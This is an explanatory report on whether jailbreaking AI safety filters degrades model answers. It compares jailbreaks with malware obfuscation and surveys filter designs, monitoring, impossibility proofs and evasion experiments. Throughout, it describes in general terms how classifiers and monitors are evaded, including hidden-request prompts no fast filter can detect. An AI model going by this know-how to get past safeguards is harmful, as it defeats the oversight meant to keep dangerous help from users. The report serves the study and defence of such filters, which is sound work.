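# Do attackers lose capability when they evade AI safety filters? The evidence from malware and from jailbreaks

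## What safety filters, jailbreaks and the jailbreak tax are

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help people do harmful things, such as break into a computer network or make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers therefore add safety filters, meaning any mechanism meant to stop a model from giving such help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting or altering a model so that it gives the help anyway.

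Many jailbreaks get a model to comply but make its answer worse than it would have been without the filter. Researchers have called this loss the jailbreak tax since 2025. If every jailbreak carries a large tax, even a filter that misses some attacks is useful, because attackers who evade it get a weaker model. But if some jailbreaks carry almost none, protection against them depends entirely on the filter blocking them. Malicious software (malware) gives a reason to doubt that the tax is unavoidable, because malware writers have disguised their programs from detectors for decades while keeping them working.

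### How developers guard a deployed model

The most basic layer is refusal training, in which developers train the model on forbidden requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests on its own. This seems to change what the model will say much more than what it can do. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions and then undid the refusals. The best methods restored nearly all of the original accuracy, so the models had kept the ability to answer.

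Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen what goes into and comes out of the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, at first used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. This pair could miss attacks in which the request and the answer each look harmless when read alone. Anthropic later replaced it with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It also added probes, which are detectors that use little computation and read the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing a reply). A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. The first version of these classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, and the later one by about 1%. A filter that blocks more attacks also tends to block more harmless requests, such as chemistry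 homework questions.

Developers differ in how they handle flagged exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system that pauses the reply partway through while a second check decides whether the content is harmful. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 hands flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes poor answers harder to interpret, because they may have come from the weaker model. This problem arose shortly after the launch in June 2026, when a well-known jailbreaker announced success against Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the published outputs were not from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic added that talking the model out of its refusals had not affected the separate classifiers.

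Account-level monitoring works more slowly, so a user can lose their account days after a jailbreak succeeds. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and relies on both bans and refusals to wear attackers down. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests.

### Jailbreaks and disguised programs

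Some jailbreaks present a request as fiction or give a false pretext for it, some translate it into another language or a code, and some add text meant only to mislead a classifier. Users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can also retrain it to stop refusing. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Causing serious harm usually requires many answers, so a jailbreak that works on one question but fails on the next is poorly suited to a long project.

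In malware, the counterpart of the safety filter is a detector, such as an antivirus product. Static detection examines a program's code without running it, while behavioural detection examines what the program does when it runs. Malware authors respond with obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it is harder to recognise or analyse but keeps its function. A function-preserving change alters how a program looks but not what it does. For example, renaming every variable in a macro that adds up a spreadsheet column doesn't change the total.

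Disguised malware must get past the detector and still do its job. Similarly, a jailbreak must get a disguised request past the safety filter and still draw an accurate answer from the model. The analogy is imperfect because a processor executes equivalent instructions to the same effect however odd they look, whereas a language model has to interpret the disguised request before it can answer.

### Measuring the tax

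The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when someone applies a jailbreak:

tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

If a model answers 80% of test questions correctly but only 60% under a jailbreak, it has lost 20 of its 80 percentage points, so the jailbreak tax is 20/80, or 25%. Anthropic reports that some jailbreaks cut a Claude model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to 32%, a tax of about 57%.

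Researchers apply the formula in two ways. Nikolić and colleagues compute jailbroken accuracy over only the questions that the jailbreak got the model to answer, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide by all the questions in the test. Suppose the invented model faces 100 questions under a jailbreak, answers 50 and gets 30 right. If we count only the answered questions, its accuracy is 60% and the tax is 25%. If we count all of them, its accuracy is 30% and the tax is 62.5%. The two results are closer when the test questions are harmless ones that the model would rarely refuse, as they were for Zhu and colleagues.

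Multiple-choice tests also distort the jailbreak tax, because a model can guess some answers correctly. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%, so a model with a baseline of 80% that had lost all its knowledge would show a tax of only 69%. A tax near 69% in this case means that the jailbreak has removed almost all of the model's knowledge.

Research on the jailbreak tax mostly uses harmless questions because few people have the expertise to grade a weapons recipe, and outside researchers seldom have an unfiltered copy of the model for comparison. Questions in biology and mathematics have known answers, but using them assumes that the tax also applies to harmful requests.

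### Getting past the filter and getting a good answer

The bypass rate is the share of forbidden requests that get past the filter, whatever the quality of the answer, so it reveals very little about whether the attacker has gained anything. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each model. One attack translated the requests into languages that are scarce in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When another language model scored the same replies for how specific and convincing they were, only 4 passed (2.7%). The researchers also read the final replies from one of the three models themselves, and 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. The scoring model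 had not been checked against human ratings on this task, so the 2.7% is approximate, but no plausible error would account for the difference between the two rates.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, combine refusal and answer quality in a single score. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply scores the average of two ratings, for specificity and convincingness, each from 0 to 1. A rambling non-answer therefore scores about the same as a refusal. The single score is useful for ranking attacks, but it doesn't show whether an attack failed because the model refused or because the answer was poor, and the two failures call for different conclusions about the filter.

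Recording the bypass rate and the jailbreak tax separately is more informative. If the tax is measured over answered questions, the attacker's yield is the bypass rate times the baseline accuracy times (1 − tax). The table applies this formula to four invented jailbreaks against a model with a baseline accuracy of 80%.

| Invented jailbreak | Bypass rate | Tax | Correct answers per 100 requests |
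|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| X | 70% | 10% | 50 |
| Y | 85% | 40% | 41 |
| Z | 90% | 70% | 22 |

Z has the highest bypass rate, but X yields more than twice as many correct answers. Retrying widens the gap. If an attacker tries each question up to three times, with the same chance of bypass each time, X's correct answers rise from 50 to 70, while Z's rise only from 22 to 24. An attacker can see a refusal and try again, but a wrong answer looks much like a right one, and someone who needed the model's expertise may not notice the mistake until something fails. Largely for this reason, Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives lower ratings to those whose output needs an expert to separate the good from the bad.

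### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Strictly, the jailbreak tax is lost capability, which means the answers get worse. Effort is the time, money, skill and number of queries that an evasion takes. Exposure is the risk that the developer notices, closes the account and repairs the weakness. Exposure can count as part of effort when the only contrast that matters is with lost capability, since neither makes the answers worse. However, an attacker can find a universal jailbreak once and share it, while exposure grows with every further request.

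Jailbreak W does not degrade the model's answers, but it works only once in a hundred tries, so the attacker has to send more queries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety tries bring the chance to about 60%. The same researchers also sent 50 harmful requests to an older open-weight model, Llama 2, a hundred times each without disguising them. By the stricter standard, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, although the other replies included incoherent and unrelated ones. Nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, but account-level monitoring on a hosted service is designed to catch patterns such as ninety near-identical forbidden requests from one account.

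Developers say they aim mainly to make jailbreaking laborious and easy to detect. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and wants the remaining ones to take enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI wants misuse to be "difficult, uncertain, and detectable". Neither aim requires jailbroken answers to be worse. OpenAI does discuss lost capability in the case of cyberattacks, which take a model dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, performance degrades and the resources the attacker needs rise exponentially.

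That argument joins two claims that need separate evidence. Some arithmetic supports the claim about performance. If a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, a model that is right 80% of the time per step finishes about 11% of attempts, and one that is right 60% of the time finishes about 0.6%. A tax of 25% per step therefore becomes 94% on the whole task. This assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody checks the work along the way. An agent that tests its own output would lose less. The claim about cost assumes that the attacker needs a new jailbreak at each turn. Universal jailbreaks remove that need, which is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking them.

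### Why the lowest tax matters more than the average

The minimum tax is the smallest capability loss among the jailbreaks that get past a given filter. It is more useful than the average tax over a collection of jailbreaks, which studies often report, because attackers don't choose jailbreaks at random. In the table, the average tax is 30%. The minimum is 10%, from X, if we exclude W because it succeeds too rarely.

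Now suppose the developer repairs the weakness that X exploits. The minimum tax jumps to 40%, and the attacker is worse off. The average over the same four jailbreaks stays at 30%, because the tax on each depends on the model's answers, not on whether the filter still lets the jailbreak through. The same problem arises with the real attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7% of its accuracy on average, but most of the 28 no longer defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest jailbreak that still defeats them reduced the model's accuracy by about 2%.

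Researchers can only take the minimum over the jailbreaks they know, so the measured minimum is an upper bound on the true one, and an undiscovered jailbreak may have a lower tax. Anthropic inferred from its own results that attackers could probably develop new jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability, because the tax varied so much between attacks. The minimum also depends on who is attacking. W belongs in the calculation for someone who can make ninety tries per question, and a novice with only published methods may face a much higher minimum than a well-funded team.

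Souly and colleagues found that their best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 out of 1 on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while picking the best of 37 jailbreaks for each question gave 0.95. The higher score assumes an attacker who tries all 37 and can tell which answer is best, so it reflects a lot of effort and some expertise as well as a low jailbreak tax.

### The two claims

One view is that disguising a request must use up some of the model's ability. The filter and the model receive the same text, so the request has to look harmless to the filter, and the model then has to work out its meaning, which takes work that would otherwise go into the answer. If a classifier also reads the output, the model must disguise its answer too. On this view, better filters raise the jailbreak tax because they force heavier disguises. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that were best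 at overcoming refusals in ordinary models also tended to do the most damage to the answers of a model that doesn't refuse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the jailbreak competes with reasoning for the same capacity, though they did not test this.

The opposing view is that an attacker can disguise a request without weakening the model's answer, just as malware can be disguised and still work. A filter and a model are different systems with different weaknesses, so a disguise that misleads the filter need not impair the model if the model can ignore it. Nikolić and colleagues conclude from the cases where the tax was near zero that it "is not inherent", although their clearest examples relied on editing the model's standing instructions or retraining it, which the ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot do. Zhu and colleagues go further and advise developers not to count on a meaningful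 loss of ability in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy.

The two views require different amounts of evidence. A developer can rely on the tax only if it is substantial for every jailbreak that gets through, including those nobody has found yet, while an attacker needs just one jailbreak with a small tax. A long list of jailbreaks with large taxes is therefore weaker support for the first view than it appears, unless there is some reason in principle why a filter could block every jailbreak with a small tax.

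## What theory proves about filters and disguise

### Why no program can detect every virus

Computer scientists have asked since the 1980s what a detector can do in principle, and they began with computer viruses. A virus is a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine every other program and always judge correctly whether it is a virus. A journal version followed in Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987). The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

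1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that accepts any program, always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Then there could also be a program, C, that contains D and runs it on C itself.
3. C does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects other programs.
4. Either way, D has misjudged C.
5. This contradicts the assumption that D is always right, so no such detector can exist.

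For any detector, Cohen's proof constructs a program that it misjudges, but a different detector may judge that program correctly. Cohen accepted that some detector can catch any particular virus, even though every detector can be evaded by some virus. Viruses that rewrite themselves as they spread are harder to detect, and later researchers showed that no error-free program can detect certain viruses of this kind. The blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) ranks the existence of undetectable viruses alongside Cohen's proof among the field's most important impossibility results.

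Cohen's result is closely related to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on what a program does and not on how its code looks. No program can check every program for such a property and always be right. To see why, imagine a program that runs a calculation and misbehaves only if the calculation ends. A program that could always predict such misbehaviour could also predict whether any calculation ends, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists several others in malware analysis, including detecting programs that misbehave only when triggered.

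An undecidability proof rules out a detector that never errs, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. Cohen himself suggested tolerating some false alarms and some misses in order to catch a large number of viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

The proof also leaves open how much capability a virus loses by evading detection. Cohen did observe that a virus can carry extra instructions that don't affect its function, so a single virus has a very large number of variants. Each variant is longer and somewhat slower but still infects. Making one takes the virus writer effort but removes no capability, so in the terms used for jailbreaks, its tax is zero.

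### The limits of obfuscation

Rice's theorem seems to favour whoever is hiding something, but a result in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, first presented in 2001) seems to favour the detector. They studied an ideal obfuscator, which would rewrite any program so that it computed the same function as before, but someone holding the rewritten code could learn no more from it than by running the program on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs. The rewritten program would lose no capability by definition, since it would do exactly what the original did. Barak and colleagues wanted to know how much it could hide.

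They proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. They constructed a family of programs whose original source code can be reconstructed from any version of the program, however scrambled. Someone who can only run the program learns practically nothing about its source. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the scrambled program makes occasional mistakes.

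This does little to help detect malware. Barak and colleagues call the leaking programs somewhat contrived, and nothing in the proof suggests that ordinary malware leaks in the same way. A malware author also needs much less than an ideal obfuscator. The author only has to keep a detector with limited time from recognizing that the program is malicious. Barak and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out weaker ways of making a program unintelligible. By 2016, when Barak surveyed the field in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, cryptographers had made progress on one of these, but their methods were still far too slow for practical use.

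### The cheapest change that gets through

Two papers from the 2000s extended the theory to include what attackers lose by evading a filter, with spam filters as their main example. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer loses something with each alteration to the message they want to send and gains something if it gets through. The spammer looks for the set of alterations that gets the message classified as harmless with the smallest total loss, and goes ahead only if the gain would be larger. The filter's designer can anticipate this and adjust the filter. In experiments on spam, filters adjusted for the spammer's best response did much better than filters trained in the ordinary way.

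Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), wrote the attacker's problem as a minimisation:

minimum cost = the smallest a(x) among all x that the filter classifies as harmless

Here x is a possible message and a(x) is what the attacker loses by sending x instead of their preferred message. The minimum tax is the special case where x is a jailbroken request and a(x) is the share of its accuracy that the model loses when answering x.

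The formula cannot show whether the minimum is above zero, because the researcher supplies the cost function. The answer depends on how much the features that trigger the filter overlap with the features the attacker needs. If a filter reacts to the word "free", a spammer selling watches can drop the word and lose nothing. But if it reacts to any link to a shop, the spammer has to remove the link, which makes the message nearly worthless. The dispute over the jailbreak tax is largely about whether safety filters react to features attackers can drop without loss or to features they need.

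Lowd and Meek also studied how much effort evasion takes when the attacker cannot see inside the filter and learns only whether it passes or blocks each message. They considered linear classifiers, which add up weighted pieces of evidence and compare the total with a threshold. An attacker can evade these while changing the message almost as little as possible, and the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the search stays manageable even for large filters. When the features are yes-or-no facts and every change counts equally, the attacker can find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

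It is unclear how much of this carries over to jailbreaks, because modern safety filters are neural networks, which are not linear. Lowd and Meek also assumed that the attacker knows how much less useful each alteration makes the attack, which someone jailbreaking a chatbot may not know.

### Judging a model's answers by their meaning

Language models can write programs, so a filter that judges those programs by what they would do faces the same limits as a virus detector. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use Rice's theorem to argue that if a developer forbids some kinds of program behaviour and permits others, no filter can apply the rule correctly to every program a model might write. The researchers concede that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real answers have a maximum length and real computers have limited memory, but they cite the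 difficulty of detecting malware as evidence that the problem remains hard.

They therefore gave a separate proof for answers of limited length, which rests on three assumptions. First, a rule about meaning that forbids an answer must also forbid any encoded version that the recipient can decode. Second, the model can apply any reversible encoding the user asks for. Third, the filter cannot determine which encodings the user can reverse. If the rule forbids even one answer, some encoding would turn that answer into the same text as any given harmless one. The filter cannot rule out that this has happened, so it must forbid the harmless answer too. The rule must therefore forbid every answer or none.

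For this report's question, the proof's weak point is its assumption that the model can apply any encoding without error. This assumes that encoding causes no jailbreak tax, which is the point in dispute. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models often make arithmetic mistakes and may not meet the assumption, although they think a model connected to a code interpreter could. The proof also has the filter act on what is merely possible. A real filter can act on what is likely, and it has much more evidence if it reads the request together with the answer.

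Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can sometimes assemble forbidden content from answers that are each permitted. This takes skill, because the user has to know how the parts fit together, but each answer may be as good as ever. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows when undecidability rules out an exact safety filter, meaning one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. Where no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs. An exact filter can therefore enforce a list of banned phrases but not a rule about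 what programs do when they run.

If outputs have a maximum length, however, there are finitely many of them, so an exact filter exists in principle, even if it is just an enormous list. When the policy is undecidable, no general method can produce that list from the length limit, but Amer and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that the filter for a particular system is unavailable or would take a lot of resources.

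A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed mix of outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. But attackers choose their requests rather than drawing them from a fixed mix, so a filter that errs once in a million ordinary exchanges may err every time on theirs. Amer and colleagues also show that the expected loss per use is at least the probability that the user is an attacker, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the smallest damage a successful attack does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, whatever the filter's average error.

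Amer and colleagues also find that a monitor can enforce a ban on a specified list of actions without error, even for unrestricted programs, if it observes every action a running program takes and can stop each one. This resembles behavioural detection of malware and could help with AI agents that act on computers. It doesn't help when the harm comes from what a person learns by reading the answer.

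### When the filter is weaker than the model

Undecidability holds for filters of any power, but filters are usually much smaller and faster than the models they guard, because a filter as large as the model would add greatly to cost and delay. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this difference in computing power can make a filter for prompts impossible. A revised version was titled *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

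The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of step-by-step computation, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have plausible candidates but no proof that such puzzles exist. The proof's other assumptions, which are closer to everyday practice, are that the filter runs much faster than the model, cannot use the model's internal workings while screening prompts, and must let ordinary prompts through. Ordinary prompts are also assumed to vary enough for a disguised one to blend in.

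Under these assumptions, Ball and colleagues start from any language model and prove that a modified version of it exists with three properties:

- An attacker can efficiently generate prompts that carry hidden harmful requests, and no sufficiently fast filter can reliably tell them from ordinary prompts.
- The modified model answers a hidden request almost exactly as the original model answers the same request in plain form.
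- On ordinary prompts the modified model nearly always behaves like the original.

The disguise works because the model has enough computation to read the hidden request and the filter does not. The model takes longer to run, but its answers are practically the same as without the disguise, so the jailbreak tax is close to zero. This is the most direct proof that the tax is not logically necessary, because it covers the quality of the answer as well as the evasion.

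The theorem applies only when the model has much more computing power than the filter. If the model can run for t steps, the theorem covers filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model could run for a million steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to fewer than about a thousand. The theorem doesn't give ε a value for any real system. It doesn't automatically cover a filter that uses a fixed percentage of the model's computation, such as 1%, because a fixed percentage of t exceeds t^ε once t is large enough. It also doesn't cover classifiers that read the model's internal activations, because they can use computation the model has already done.

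A more serious limitation is that the proof relies on a model modified to find and carry out hidden requests. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but they give two reasons to take the result seriously. First, a regulator or other outside body may want a filter that works on any company's model, and a single model that defeats all such filters is enough to rule out a general guarantee. Second, weaknesses that seemed contrived have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in the blockchain platform Ethereum. Experts had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity.

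The argument about regulators is sound, but it shows only that nobody can certify a fast external filter without knowing something about the model behind it, and a developer usually does know something about its own model. The Ethereum case is a reason to look for similar weaknesses in real models, but it isn't evidence that they have them. Public accounts have tended to leave out these limits. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the results should hold for any filter-based system, but the theorem proves only that some models have prompts that no fast filter can catch.

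A filter on the model's answers could still recognise a harmful reply to a hidden request, so Ball and colleagues treat output filters separately. They prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result requires harm that is hard to recognise, and whatever finally determines that harm, such as the user or the outside world, may need far more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a long business plan with a concealed harmful effect than for a plainly written recipe. If recovering the harmful content took a great deal of computation, the disguise would also make more work for the user.

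### A claimed floor on harmful answers

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (July 2026), Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay try to establish a limit that applies to alignment methods in general use. They first argue that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely without making any of them impossible. If training multiplies the probability of each harmful answer by some number above zero, the total probability of harmful answers stays above zero. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the assumption.

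Dutt and colleagues then add a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times for each prompt, for example by drawing several replies and choosing the safest. Their central proposition is that, for any such limit, the rate of harmful answers cannot fall below some positive floor. As stated, this is wrong, because a filter that refuses every request makes no queries and has a harmful rate of zero. One of their supporting theorems avoids the problem by comparing the filter with an ideal one that removes only harmful answers. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and, like Ball and colleagues' result, shows only that some hard cases exist. Dutt and colleagues only sketch their proofs.

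Even if a filter had to return one of the model's replies, the floor on how often it returned a harmful one could be negligible. Suppose 20% of the replies to a prompt are harmful and the filter recognises harm perfectly. If it draws four replies, the chance that all four are harmful is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. With sixteen replies, the chance is less than one in a hundred billion. A much higher floor would have to come from the filter misclassifying replies, or from prompts to which nearly every reply is harmful.

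Dutt and colleagues tested simple filters around several models, allowing them 1, 4, 16 or 64 queries per prompt. With the filter that usually did best, the harmful rate for a small Llama model fell from 42% with 1 query to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the largest model in their main results, from Nvidia's Nemotron series, it fell from 24% to 12% and then to 9%. They interpret these figures as a plateau above zero. But the Nemotron model's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, and four query limits are too few to tell a plateau from a slow decline.

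Both the filters and the test for harmful answers relied largely on keywords, and Dutt and colleagues had no human ratings to check either against. The experiments therefore show that crude filters let some answers through, which is weak evidence about trained classifiers. Dutt and colleagues did not measure whether those answers were worse than the model's normal ones, so the experiments provide no evidence on the tax.

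### From existence to real models

Ball and colleagues' theorem proves that evading a filter without losing capability is possible. An argument that disguise must always use up some of a model's ability therefore has to rest partly on a fact about real models, for example that they are unreliable at working out what a disguised request means.

The modified model in the theorem carries out its hidden computation correctly every time, because it runs an exact algorithm. A real language model working through a long computation in text can make a mistake at any step. If it got each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrected itself, it would complete a thousand steps without error on only about 37% of attempts. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed on about 90%. A disguise that put more computation between the filter and the request would therefore tend to cause more failures in an unreliable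 model, and this effect would shrink as models became more reliable. No theorem gives these error rates, and they may differ widely between models and between disguises.

It is also unknown how hard it would be to find an evasion that loses no capability. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker generates hidden requests about as quickly as an honest user generates prompts, but only because the model has a matching mechanism for reading them. An attacker facing a real model has no such mechanism and has to search. Lowd and Meek's bound on the length of the search applies to linear classifiers, and none of the proofs about language models gives a comparable bound for a deployed filter. Even if a jailbreak that loses no capability exists for every current model, finding it could be easy or could take months.

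Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. This suggests what blocking every low-tax jailbreak would require, but they have not proved that it would be enough. A filter as powerful as the model could understand any disguised request that the model can understand and still fail to recognise it as harmful. Ball and colleagues also observe that a filter that powerful would itself need to be kept aligned.

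## Experiments that disguise malware and check whether it still works

Theory shows that an attacker can in principle use a disguise without losing any capability, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Researchers can test this directly with malware by disguising working programs, then checking whether detectors still catch the programs and whether the programs still work.

### How the experiments are built

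Researchers start with a set of malicious programs, often adding harmless ones to check for false alarms. They make disguised copies using changes meant to preserve what the programs do. They then submit the originals and the copies to several detectors, often through VirusTotal, a Google service that scans each file with more than 60 antivirus products. To check whether the disguised copies still work, they run them and compare their behaviour with that of the originals.

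Unless an experiment checks that the disguised programs still work, a fall in detection is weak evidence of what the attacker has gained. Suppose detectors miss 10 of 100 malicious programs before disguise and 50 after, but the disguise breaks half of the programs. The attacker then has 25 usable programs if detectors miss working and broken ones equally often, and none if they miss only the broken ones.

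Researchers often don't check whether disguised malware still works, or check only superficially. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) reports that of more than 1,600 recent papers on misleading machine-learning systems, only about 40 dealt with malware. Many of those altered only the numbers that a detector computes from a program, so there was no disguised program to run. The paper also compares six attacks on malware detectors, including its own. For two of them, the only assurance that the malware still worked was an argument that the changes could not have affected it. Such an argument can be sound, but it assumes that the tool making the changes has no bugs.

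Even a careful test can miss changes in behavior, because no program can decide in general whether two other programs behave alike, for much the same reason that no program can detect every virus. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore count a disguised program as equivalent to the original if it passes every test in a chosen set. It may still behave differently in ways those tests don't check.

These experiments also vary widely in other ways, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 572 papers on obfuscation and its analysis, about a third of which involved malware. It found no generally accepted way to measure how strong a disguise is, and only 20 of the papers included experiments with people.

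### Why changing the numbers is easier than changing the program

A machine-learning detector converts a program into a list of numbers, called features, and then judges the list. DREBIN, an academic detector for Android apps, checks for many items, such as permissions and web addresses, and records a 1 for each one present and a 0 for each one absent. Someone who knows how the detector weighs these features can calculate which ones to change so that the list looks harmless, and turning a 0 into a 1 on paper takes no effort.

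The attacker, however, needs a working app with those features, and no formula turns a list of features back into an app. Many different apps share the same list, and some lists match no working app at all. Adding one item usually means adding the code that supports it, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as:

features of the disguised program = x + δ + η

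Here x stands for the original features, δ for the change the attacker wanted and η for the side effects of making that change in a real program. The side effects can make the program look more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. Images don't have this problem, because an attacker can change one pixel and leave the rest alone. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) states that a disguised file has to retain a valid format, the ability to run and the original harmful behaviour.

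The framework that Pierazzi and colleagues propose asks four things of a realistic attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. It may be possible to add code, for example, but not to remove any safely.
- The program must keep its meaning, as judged by the chosen tests.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The disguise must survive any clean-up that the defender does before scanning, such as deleting code that never runs.

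Many changes that preserve function fail the last two conditions. For instance, an app that requests a permission it never uses can still work as before, but a defender can spot the unused permission and ignore it.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attacker can disguise a program to evade a detector only if some permitted change to the program's features would evade it. Even if such a change exists, it may be impossible to make in a working program, so an experiment that alters only features can count evasions that no attacker could carry out.

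To test whether realistic attacks are possible, Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, DREBIN, and added code from harmless apps to the malicious ones so that the added code would never run. All of the resulting apps evaded DREBIN, excluding those on which the researchers' tool crashed. These made up 10% to 15% of the total, depending on how harmless the disguised app had to look. Disguising an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

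The check on function was much weaker than the check on evasion. The researchers installed and started each disguised app on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone, and they acknowledge that this could not explore everything an app does. They didn't test whether the apps could still steal data or do whatever else they were built for. The apps probably could, because the added code never runs and the original code stays in place. The disguise also shouldn't help against behavioural detection, since the app would behave exactly as it did before.

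### How many disguised apps still run

Hammad, Garcia and Malek (2018) ran the largest study that properly tested whether disguised apps still worked, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations*. They used seven obfuscation tools to apply 29 kinds of change to 3,000 harmless and 3,000 malicious Android apps, producing 73,362 disguised apps. They scanned these with 61 antivirus products and focused on the 21 most popular. Their detection score combines the share of malicious apps that a product catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, so both misses and false alarms lower it.

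The average score fell from 87% on the original apps to 67% on the disguised ones. One trivial change that left the program code untouched lowered it to 60%. The average was 61% whether an app had a single code change or several changes combined. Newer apps were also harder to catch even without disguise, with the score falling from 87% for original apps from 2012 and 2013 to 53% for those from 2016 and 2017, a larger drop than disguising apps caused overall.

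To test function, Hammad and colleagues chose 250 original apps and one disguised copy of each from every tool, 1,750 copies in all. They installed the copies on a phone and sent each one the same 1,000 random taps and other events as its original. They then compared which components of the app ran and which errors occurred. Of the 1,750 copies:

- 1,341 (77%) installed.
- 1,069 (61%) ran the same components with the same errors as the original.
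- 634 (36%) did so in the same order.

The last figure greatly exaggerates the damage. One of the tools only replaced each app's digital signature, which doesn't alter the code. Of its 250 copies, 248 ran the same components as the originals, but only 150 ran them in the same order. The order evidently varies from run to run even when an app is undamaged, so 61% is the better estimate of how many copies still worked.

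That estimate is probably too high, because the 250 apps came from those that every tool had managed to process. In the wider collection, the five tools for which Hammad and colleagues report a success rate produced a valid app only 30% to 70% of the time. Running the same components also doesn't prove that an app's harmful function survived, because random taps may never trigger it.
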